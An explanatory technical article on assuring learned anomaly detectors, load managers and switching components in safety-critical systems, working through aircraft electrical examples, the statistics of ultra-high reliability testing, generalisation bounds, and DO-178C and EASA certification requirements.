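# Learned anomaly detection, optimisation and reconfiguration in safety-critical systems: what assurance they need and what cannot yet be proved

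## What do anomaly detection, optimisation and reconfiguration do in a safety-critical system?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury or severe damage. Flight controls, railway signalling and the emergency power supply of a nuclear plant are examples. Engineers have traditionally specified the behaviour of each part of such a system in advance, as rules or as circuits. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from fitting a model, often a neural network, to data.

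Researchers have proposed learned components for three jobs that are older than machine learning. Anomaly detection means deciding from measurements whether a system is departing from normal behaviour. Optimisation means choosing settings that improve some measure, such as fuel use, within limits. Reconfiguration means changing the structure of a system or its control laws, usually to keep it working after a fault.

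### From measurement to action

In spacecraft engineering, fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is the sequence of noticing a fault, locating it and restoring a safe state. *Towards the standardization of FDIR in Europe* (Rosa, Radu and Girouart, 2024) treats it as the active part of a spacecraft's health management. The vocabulary is fairly settled. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) glossary, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of a property from its acceptable condition, and a failure as a permanent loss of the ability to perform a required function. A generator with a worn bearing has a fault but still produces power. FDIR is useful because there is often time to act between a fault and a failure.

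The system takes measurements, detects an anomaly, locates the fault, decides what to do and acts. Anomaly detection covers the early steps and reconfiguration the last one. Optimisation usually runs all the time in a healthy system. After a fault, it is used to decide what to do, for instance when there is no longer enough power for everything.

A mistake in an early step spoils the later ones, even if they work perfectly. *VTOL Failure Detection and Recovery by Utilizing Redundancy* (2022) reports a demonstration in which one motor of a vertical-takeoff aircraft was shut down. When the controller received notice of the failure, it spread the work over the remaining motors and control surfaces, and the aircraft kept to its route. Without that notice, the controller kept sending commands to the dead motor, and the aircraft strayed far from its path in cruising flight.

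### Conventional methods and learned ones

The oldest anomaly detector is a limit check, which raises an alarm if, for example, a temperature stays above a set value for longer than a confirmation time. When a quantity matters enough, designers fit three sensors and use majority voting, so that two good readings override one bad one. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional satellite fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) as relying on thresholds, confirmation times and human operators. It handles known failure modes but is poor at detecting slow degradation and faults nobody anticipated.

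Their alternative is an autoencoder, a neural network that encodes its input into an internal representation and then tries to rebuild the input from it. The data came from four reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite, on a European Space Agency (ESA) mission. Each input $X$ is a block of 16 successive samples from 16 measurement channels. The network trains only on normal blocks, so it learns to rebuild those well and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The size of the reconstruction error is the anomaly score:

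$$s(X) = \lVert X - \hat{X} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{X}$ is the rebuilt block. An alarm follows when $s(X)$ passes a threshold. The detector separated normal from abnormal blocks almost perfectly, though the researchers had made the abnormal ones themselves by adding noise, offsets and spikes to good data. They set the threshold to keep false alarms below one in a thousand normal blocks. That sounds strict, but a satellite that checked one block per second could still raise up to 86 false alarms a day. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) uses a harder test, real telemetry from three ESA missions in which experts had marked the anomalies.

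Conventional optimisation uses tuned control settings or a fixed order of priority. For example, an Airbus A320 running on one generator automatically cuts power to some galley equipment. The learned counterpart is a control policy, a function from measurements to actions that a computer tunes by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained one on 3,500 simulated emergencies in a small model power grid, varying the starting loads and the fault's location and duration. Once a second, the policy selects one of 16 actions, which determine how much demand to disconnect at four points in the grid.

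Conventional reconfiguration follows a table of fallback modes. *A Benchmark on Reliability of Complex Discrete Systems* (2017) describes the emergency power supply of a nuclear plant, where each busbar (a heavy conductor from which many circuits draw power) has a fixed ranking of sources. If the source in use fails, circuit breakers isolate it and connect the next one down. *HUGO* (2024) instead uses deep reinforcement learning to choose a power grid's topology, meaning which parts connect to which. A trained policy is hard to assure largely because, unlike a ranking, it has no rows that an inspector can check for safety one by one. ESA's handbook group on fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) still lists AI-based FDIR as an open research topic.

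### An aircraft electrical system

A hypothetical twin-engined airliner has a left and a right generator, each able to supply 100 kW. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) Each generator feeds its own busbar. A third, essential busbar feeds the flight displays and radios, and draws its power from the left busbar unless it is switched to the right one. Demand in cruise is 130 kW, of which 25 kW is essential. Contactors, which are heavy-duty electrically operated switches, connect and disconnect all these parts.

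Three learned components run the system. A detector reads voltages and currents and flags a failing generator, a load manager allocates the available power, and a switching component opens and closes the contactors. If the left generator starts to fail, the detector flags it and the load manager cuts demand from 130 kW to under 100 kW by dropping ovens and cabin entertainment. The switching component then opens the left generator's contactor, checks that it is open, and closes the tie between the two busbars.

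Reconfiguration has to happen fast. In the aircraft power network in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), the controller has 20 milliseconds to disconnect a failed generator and 100 milliseconds to restore power to the essential busbar. Before it closes one contactor, a test must show that another is open, because otherwise it could connect the healthy generator to the failed one. The division between load manager and switching component is partly a matter of convention. In *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017), a single load management system both sets the contactors so that loads get power within the battery's limits and disconnects unhealthy generators.

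A similar detector already exists in the laboratory. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* (Guzman, Babiceanu and Peköz, 2026) describes a small neural network trained on simulated signals from an electrical network modelled on the Boeing 787's. It classified 96.94% of test records correctly in software and 95.87% on a chip of the kind an aircraft might carry. On the chip, the slowest classification took 14.4 milliseconds. A 20-millisecond deadline would then leave less than 6 milliseconds to collect the record and open the contactor.

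Each of the three components in the airliner can do harm in its own way:

- If the detector misses a fault, a failing generator stays connected and can damage equipment or start a fire. If it raises a false alarm, the aircraft throws away half its generating capacity for nothing.
- If the load manager sheds too little, 130 kW lands on a 100 kW generator, whose protection trips, and now both generators are gone. It can also shed the wrong thing.
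- If the switching component closes the tie too early, it feeds the fault. If it refuses to close it, the essential busbar stays dead beside a perfectly good generator.

The last of these has happened in a system without machine learning. On 15 September 2006 an Airbus A319 was cruising over France with its left generator switched off after an earlier fault. A generator on the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine, was supplying the left side instead. *Report on the serious incident to Airbus A319-111, registration G-EZAC* (2009), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, traces what followed to a bad contact inside one control unit. The unit falsely registered a current from the disconnected generator. It was designed to treat a current above about 25 amperes for about 140 milliseconds as a sign that the generator's contactor had welded shut, so it locked out the tie on that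 side to stop other sources from driving the generator as a motor. The contactor was fine, but the lockout cut the left busbar off from every healthy source, and the essential busbar lost power too.

The aircraft lost its autopilot, the captain's displays and all its radios. For about ten minutes it disappeared from French controllers' screens, while another airliner was heading for the same airspace at the same height. The crew reported that they pressed the button for switching the essential busbar to the other side several times without result, and investigators never found out why it didn't work. The manufacturer's analysis had assumed that crews would always make this changeover in good time, typically in about a minute. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2009) later made an automatic changeover compulsory.

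This case is useful because nearly everything after the false reading worked as designed. The locating step identified the wrong part as faulty, and a sensible protective action then caused the damage. A learned detector sending its output to a conventional switch could produce the same sequence.

Contactors are also a physical hazard. The AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2009* (2009) describes a Boeing 777 in which arcing inside two main power contactors during engine start produced enough heat to breach their casings.

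### How bad, and how often

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Aviation grades hazards by what would happen to the aircraft and the people in it if a function failed or misbehaved, and limits how often that may occur. The table follows *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aeroplanes.

| Severity class | Effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
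|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

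The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million flight hours. They then assumed at most a hundred different catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them: $10^{-7} / 100 = 10^{-9}$ per flight hour. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a condition at that limit has an expected count of 0.09 over the life of the whole fleet. This fits the verbal definition that nobody expects the event ever to happen to any aircraft of the type.

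Besides meeting the numerical target, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If one wrong output from the switching component could permanently cut the airliner's electrical power, the design would fail this requirement no matter how well the component had performed in tests.

The classes depend on judgements that can be wrong. Before the A319 incident, the loss of a single main generator channel was classed as minor. The AAIB concluded that the hazard was more serious than the authorities had assessed, because the same loss could have happened in cloud and close to the ground.

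Failure rates work well for parts that wear out or break at random, but poorly for design mistakes, because every copy of an item has the same mistake. The FAA (2015) found that a Boeing 787 left powered for 248 days could lose all its alternating current, because a software counter in the generator control units would overflow and all the units would shut down together, so having several gave no protection. For mistakes of this kind, aviation relies on the development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously a manufacturer must specify, build and check an item. The grade depends on how severe the effects of a malfunction could be, so an item whose malfunction could be catastrophic normally needs level A, the strictest.

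Industrial plants and railways grade how dependable a safety function must be using the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Each level sets a range of permitted failure rates and the development methods required. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues) equates both SIL 4 and DAL A with about one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or one in roughly 114,000 years. This figure is useful as an order of magnitude, but a DAL is a grade of development rigour and has no failure rate of its own.

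They also contrast that figure with the 99% accuracy that counts as excellent for ordinary AI. The gap is enormous, but accuracy measures wrong answers per input, while the target measures dangerous events per hour. Converting one to the other requires knowing how often the component answers, which of its errors matter, and what happens after an error.

### Changing in service, and acting alone

A frozen model does not change in service, so the model that flies is the one that was tested, and a typical frozen network always gives the same output for the same input. A model that learns online keeps adjusting itself in service. *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) shows the benefit in a simulated flight where the rudder jams at 1.5 seconds. The aircraft's measured motion drifts away from the model's predictions, and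 when the gap crosses a threshold, the model starts updating itself. After a short transient, the other control surfaces have taken over the rudder's share of the control and the aircraft follows its commands again. But the updated model now in control has not been tested. This is awkward because safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system behaves deterministically and safely across all its functions, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024).

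Test evidence for a frozen model also has limits, which engineers write down as an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. For the airliner's detector, the ODD might specify the generator model, the range of loads and temperatures, and the sensors that must be working.

These components can have different degrees of authority. The detector might only light a caption and leave the decision to the pilots. The switching component might act by itself while a pilot watches and can reverse it, or it might act without a pilot supervising. EASA's levels of AI follow a similar progression. The deadline often determines how much authority a component has, because a crew that needs a minute cannot supervise a decision due in 100 milliseconds. Even when there is time, the FAA expects a manufacturer that relies on crew action to show that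 pilots will recognise the problem and can respond soon enough, and advice that is usually right may still mislead them.

So the assurance a learned component needs depends on what its output can cause, and on what else stands in the way. Take the airliner again, with illustrative numbers. A dangerous generator fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and the detector misses one such fault in a hundred. If nothing else would catch it, the dangerous combination has a probability of

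$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-7}$$

per flight hour, which is tolerable for a hazardous outcome and a hundred times too frequent for a catastrophic one. Add a plain overcurrent relay that fails to act one time in a thousand, and the figure drops to $10^{-10}$. The detector is no better than before; the relay has taken over most of the burden of proof. (Run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor can overrule an untrusted component, builds on the same idea.) But the multiplication holds only if the detector and the relay fail independently. If both take their readings from the same current sensor, one bad contact can defeat them together.

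## Can a learned component be proved infallible?

A learned component cannot be proved infallible, and regulators do not require it to be. They require failures to be rare enough given their consequences, and they approve generators and relays knowing that some will break. The manufacturer must supply evidence for the failure rate it claims. The airliner calculation above assumed that the detector misses one generator fault in a hundred and that the relay fails one time in a thousand. Testing can support figures of that size, but it normally cannot support a figure near one in a billion per hour. Engineers then need another kind of evidence, which is hard to find for learned components.

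A mathematical proof can show that a network has a precise property for every input in a stated set. But "recognises every failing generator" is not a precise property when the developers have defined a failing generator only through examples.

### How long a test would take

Suppose a component fails at a constant rate of $p$ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is

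$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

Once this probability has dropped to 5%, a tester who has seen no failures can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$. That happens at $n = \ln 20 / p$, or about $3/p$. The table applies this formula to the aviation limits.

| Severity of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one test rig | Time on 100 rigs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
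| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | About a day |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about $4.7/p$. Experience in service doesn't provide enough evidence either. The illustrative fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies 90 million hours in 30 years. If the component never failed in that time, the manufacturer could claim a rate below about one failure per 30 million hours, but by then the whole fleet would have retired.

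*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines ways around this. Its target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. With one copy on test, the first failure would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years.

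One way around this problem is to repair each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly following a straight line on a logarithmic scale. At ten inputs a second, the target is $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. The extrapolated line reaches it after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

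*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging any software brings diminishing returns. Frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run can show that it hasn't. This risk is greater for a neural network, because retraining it on the cases it got wrong can change its behaviour on cases it used to get right.

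Another workaround is redundancy, in which three teams each write a version of the program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of system failure per hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

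Tests can't establish independence at this level. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably not catch a single joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent, which would put the joint failure rate a thousand times too low. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason that doesn't depend on programmers making the same mistakes. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. There is no obvious reason why networks would be different. Three detectors trained on the same recordings are likely to have difficulty detecting the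 same faint bearing fault.

Components that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough to meet their target. The airliner's switching component looks like such a case. If a generator fails once in 100,000 flight hours (again an illustrative number) and a wrong response would be catastrophic, the component must respond wrongly no more than once in 10,000 failures. Showing this takes 30,000 simulated failures without an error, or less than nine hours of testing at one per second.

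A component that monitors the network continuously, however, can also open a contactor when nothing is wrong, and the relevant measure of exposure to that error is flight hours. The simulated failures must also resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers can be trusted. They also reject the fixed limit that some readers attribute to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

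Their original argument was about belief. Imagine an observer with no prior opinion who watches a system run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. In their model, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it gets through the next 1,000 is one half. An observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more. Someone who starts out confident can claim more, but nearly all of that confidence predates the test, and a developer's record doesn't justify much of it. After $n$ successful projects with the same method, and no other information, the probability that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so ten successes still leave a one-in-twelve chance of a bad product.

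### What test data can show

Developers usually judge a learned component by its error rate on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. The measured rate differs from the true one by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the difference. To know the true rate to within $e$, with a probability of at most $d$ of being wrong, it is enough to have

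$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/d)}{2e^2}$$

independent samples. For $e = 0.001$ and 99.9% confidence ($d = 0.001$), that is about 3.8 million samples. Halving $e$ quadruples the number. The inequality is pessimistic because it holds whatever the true error rate is. A detector that made no errors at all would need only about 6,900 samples to support a rate below 0.001 with the same confidence.

The word "independent" is the difficult one. If the airliner's detector classified the state of the network 1,000 times a second, it would collect 3.8 million samples in just over an hour. All of them would come from one flight, with the same generator in much the same weather. Suppose that the correlation between one error and the next is 0.999 and dies away steadily after that. The effective number of samples is then

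$$n \times \frac{1-0.999}{1+0.999}$$

or about 1,900. For rare faults it is safer to count faults than readings. A thousand readings of one failing bearing are close to being a single example.

The samples must also come from the conditions in which the component will work. If the data in service differ from the test data (distribution shift), the inequality still holds for the test conditions, but not necessarily for those in service. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, describes a speech recogniser for air traffic control that developers had trained only on recordings from French airports. It was less robust when the researchers tested it on a wider range of accents. Conditions can also change after approval, so the problem remains throughout the component's service life.

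When test data are scarce, a developer might hope to work from the training error instead. That error flatters the model, because training selects whatever does well on those examples. A generalisation bound limits the gap between the training error and the true error. The simplest kind requires Hoeffding's inequality to hold at once for every model that training could have produced. If there are $H$ such models, the gap is at most

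$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln H + \ln(2/d)}{2n}}$$

A tiny network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32{,}000}$ possible settings. With a million independent training examples, the gap is at most about 0.11. For a network with a million weights, the same formula gives 3.3. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is what researchers call vacuous, meaning it gives no information. Sharper bounds exist, but they tend to be vacuous for large networks too.

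The MLEAP consortium (Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis) tried several bounds, first on a small image-classification task and then on three aviation systems. The bounds were tight enough to be useful on fairly small networks, but too loose to guarantee anything on deep ones. One of the systems was a network meant to reproduce the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones, and there even a low average error had limited value. The network predicts a score for each manoeuvre, and the drone takes the one with the lowest score. Where two scores differ by only 1%, a small error can make the drone take the wrong manoeuvre.

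*MLEAP*, the project's summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, warns that some measures used to predict generalisation correlate negatively with it, so a better score goes with a worse model. The consortium also struggled to measure directly whether a dataset is complete and representative, although every bound of this kind assumes it is. It recommends supplementing the bounds with simulation, analysis of individual errors, and conformal prediction, which gives each output a range that should contain the right answer a stated share of the time. These are sensible additions, but conformal prediction also assumes that new data resemble the old, and none of the three gets a deep network anywhere near one in a billion.

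### Conventional software has the same problem

Nobody has tested flight software for 340,000 years either, which raises the question of why a neural network should have to meet a stricter standard. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid giving software a failure probability and rely on development assurance levels instead. In industry, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, although its own guidance accepts that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

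The best argument for accepting software on design evidence is the record of aircraft software. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) states that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to do what its specification required. The methods behind this record are slow but fairly elementary: code reviews, automated analysis of the source code, and testing. Where software has contributed to accidents, the fault lay in the requirements. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not deal properly with a single faulty sensor.

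Littlewood and Strigini are less satisfied with the aviation guideline of the time. In their view, it demanded a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted a weaker kind of evidence. Good practice helps developers avoid and remove faults, so it can support a claim that a program has none, but not a claim that it has a particular failure rate, such as one in a billion. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) argues that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are improbable enough are often wrong. Flight software has a good record, but nobody knows exactly how much of that is due to the development process.

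The reply only partly works for a learned component. Reviewers can ask which requirement each line of flight software serves, because someone wrote the line to serve one. They can do the same with the code that runs a network, which mostly multiplies and adds. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no one chose an individual weight to meet a requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that showing an implementation is correct depends largely on understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Reviewers can still inspect the data and the training process, but such inspections have no comparable flight record.

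Better tools for interpreting neural networks would not remove the other difficulty. Design evidence best supports the claim that a program may have no faults, but a learned component with a measured error rate certainly has some. The laboratory fault detector modelled on the Boeing 787's electrical network got about 3% of its test records wrong, so nobody can argue that it is probably perfect. A developer could argue only for a narrower claim, for instance that the component never closes the tie while the failed generator is still connected.

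### Combining earlier evidence with failure-free running

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to combine design evidence and test results without overstating either. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. Few assessors have grounds for such a detailed prior. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that using a standard "neutral" prior instead adds unjustified assumptions, which can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare or absent.

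The assessor therefore states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% sure that this software has no faults". Many priors fit that statement. The method updates all of them and keeps the most pessimistic answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) sets out the method in general form.

In the simplest case, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that there are no faults, and the software has handled $k$ demands without failing. The most pessimistic prior puts all the remaining belief, $1-\theta$, on a single failure probability $x$. The guaranteed chance of handling the next $m$ demands is then

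$$\min_x \frac{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-x)^{k+m}}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-x)^{k}}$$

The worst $x$ is an intermediate value, because the tests would almost certainly have exposed a large one and a tiny one would do little harm. With $\theta = 0.9$ and 10,000 demands handled without failure, the guaranteed chance of handling another 10,000 is about 97%, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's observer without an opinion. Over a much longer future, the guarantee falls back towards the original 90%.

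Since the guarantee is strongest over a short period ahead, it suits deployment in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one such scheme, confidence bootstrapping, for self-driving vehicles. The operator starts with a limited deployment, which the guarantee justifies for a fixed period, and expands it as safe operation accumulates. The risk at first is small but real, and the people near the vehicles bear it. Regulators might accept that risk for a slow shuttle bus but not for an airliner.

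Learned components gain less from this, because the assessor can't claim that they may be perfect. The assessor can instead say something like "I am 90% sure that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands". Failure-free operation can raise the 90%, but it can never justify a better figure than one in 10,000, because a true failure probability of exactly one in 10,000 is always consistent with the assessor's statement. A better figure has to come from other evidence, which the assessor of a deep network already lacked.

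The basic method also assumes that demands are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers the case where they are not. Salako and Muhammad report from related work that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

### From a safety target to an error rate

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, works backwards from the safety target to the error rate a network may have. The example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A camera supplies 12 images as the aircraft approaches, a neural network checks each one for the sign, and simple logic confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The pilot is still the main safeguard, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. The safety assessment allows the network to cause a missing warning on at most 2 flights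 in 10,000.

The system misses a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images. If the network misses each image with probability $q$, independently of the others, this has the probability

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} q^i (1-q)^{12-i}$$

The sum reaches the limit of 0.0002 at $q = 0.124$. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that value the sum is about 0.00005. So a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could be good enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the error rate to within 0.012, half the margin, requires 26,393 independent test images.

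The calculation again assumes independence, but the 12 images show one sign, in the same light, within a few seconds. If fog or a dirty lens hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in all of them. In the extreme case, where the network misses either every image or none, it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and concludes that the method can set requirements but can't verify that a network meets them. This slightly understates the problem, because a network can meet the requirement for single images and still fail the one for whole signs. The figure of 0.1 is therefore safe only if developers also test complete approaches to a sign. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work, and says that omitting them makes the present requirements too optimistic.

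Testing complete approaches is possible here. By the $3/p$ rule, showing with 95% confidence that the probability of a missed sign is at most 0.0002 per approach takes 15,000 independent approaches without a miss. A manufacturer could collect that many, but the required number would be higher if the pilot were not also looking out of the window.

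## What does aerospace certification require of a learned component?

Aerospace certification requires manufacturers to develop each component with a rigour that matches the harm it could do. For conventional software, the evidence consists of written requirements, code that engineers can trace back to them, and tests of both. A learned component can go through the same steps, but they reveal much less about it. Regulators are therefore developing a substitute that focuses on the data and the training. In Europe, this substitute consists of detailed guidance and a first set of draft rules, which do not yet cover components whose malfunction could be hazardous or catastrophic.

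### How regulators approve conventional software

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers determine what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed or misbehaved. They then use ARP4754, a guideline from SAE International, to assign each function a development assurance level based on the severity of those effects. If a wrong command from the airliner's switching component could leave the aircraft without electrical power, the function gets level A. Hazardous effects lead to level B, major ones to C and minor ones to D.

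The system's architecture can lower the assurance level a component needs. If two independent items would both have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, ARP4754 lets the manufacturer develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B.

DO-178C, a guideline for airborne software that the standards body RTCA published in 2011, then sets the tasks for each level. It lists 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Developers write high-level requirements for what the software must do, refine them into low-level requirements that a programmer can code from, and write the code. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Testers derive tests from the requirements.

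Finally, the developers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule might declare a generator failed when its voltage is below 100 volts and has been there for 10 milliseconds (illustrative numbers). Three tests satisfy level A for this rule: one with both conditions true, and two with only one condition true, a different one each time.

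Code coverage identifies code that tests written from the requirements never run. It can't show that the software is correct, and it wasn't designed to. If the tests never run a line, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line doesn't belong in the program. This works because the behaviour of rule-based code lies largely in its branches, so when no test runs a branch, some of the program's behaviour hasn't been checked.

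### The same steps on a small network

Suppose that the airliner's detector is a tiny neural network (all its numbers are illustrative). It has two inputs: $u$, the fraction of normal voltage that has gone missing, and $r$, the strength of the ripple on the voltage, from 0 to 1. It computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; u + r - 0.2)$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\; u - 2r - 0.1)$$

$$y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

and reports a failing generator when $y$ is above 0.1. Training chose all nine numbers to fit recordings that engineers had labelled. Some recordings show failing generators, whose voltage sags and ripples. Others show healthy generators, whose voltage sags smoothly for a moment when a large pump starts.

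| Case | $u$ | $r$ | $y$ | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, steady load | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | Healthy | Healthy |
| Failing, voltage rippling | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Failing | Failing |
| Healthy, pump starting | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | Healthy | Healthy |
| Dead, no voltage at all | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | Healthy | Failing |

The network passes the first three tests. The first test alone runs every line of the program, and the three together achieve full coverage even by the level A standard, because they produce both outcomes of each maximum and of the final decision. Yet the network classifies a completely dead generator as healthy, and by a wider margin than it does the pump start.

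The first problem is that the requirements were incomplete. Nobody wrote down that a dead generator counts as failed, because it was so obvious. The recordings were part of the specification, since they were supposed to show what failure looks like, but they didn't include a dead generator either.

Tracing doesn't help either, because the factor of −2 in front of $h_2$ serves no particular requirement. Training produced this value because it made the pump starts come out right. An engineer can work this out afterwards with nine numbers, but a useful network has thousands or millions. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, explains that the low-level requirements of such a component are the learned network itself. The designer can't derive them from the higher-level requirements or validate them by showing that they cover those requirements.

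A competent tester would probably have tried a dead generator anyway, but would then have found the error by imagining the failure, without help from the coverage measurement. Imagining failures works poorly for a network with hundreds of inputs. The FAA sees the same difficulty in failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways an item can fail and trace the consequences of each, because a network may behave in odd ways that nobody can identify in advance.

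### What EASA asks for instead

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its AI Concept Paper, 283 pages of objectives for machine-learning applications. EASA can refer applicants to it in individual certification projects, although it isn't law. The objectives fall into four building blocks: an analysis of the application, assurance of the AI, human factors, and mitigation of the remaining risk.

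The applicant first characterises the application by identifying the system's users, the tasks they will carry out with it, and who does what in each operating scenario, and by stating the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system is meant to work. EASA insists on this early because the description determines which data the developers must collect. For the small detector, this is the first good opportunity to check whether the developers have recordings of failed generators.

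The applicant then classifies the system by its authority. The definitions below are EASA's, and the examples apply them to the airliner.

| Level | Relationship with the user | In the airliner |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Augments what a person can perceive or analyse | The detector displays trends in generator health |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide and to choose an action | The detector recommends switching off the left generator |
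| 2A | Acts within a fixed division of tasks, under full human oversight | The load manager sheds galley power, and the crew can restore it |
| 2B | Shares a goal with the person, and the two can redivide tasks as they go | The crew and the load manager agree on what to shed |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, with a person as safeguard | The switching component acts while someone monitors it remotely |
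| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | The switching component acts alone |

At Level 1 the person carries out every action. At Level 2 the system may act, but the person must be able to oversee and override it at any time. That condition is hard for the switching component to meet, because no pilot can oversee an action with a 100-millisecond deadline. The manufacturer might argue for Level 2 because a pilot can still reverse the switching afterwards. A regulator might reply that an override nobody can use in time leaves the system at Level 3, which Issue 02 doesn't cover.

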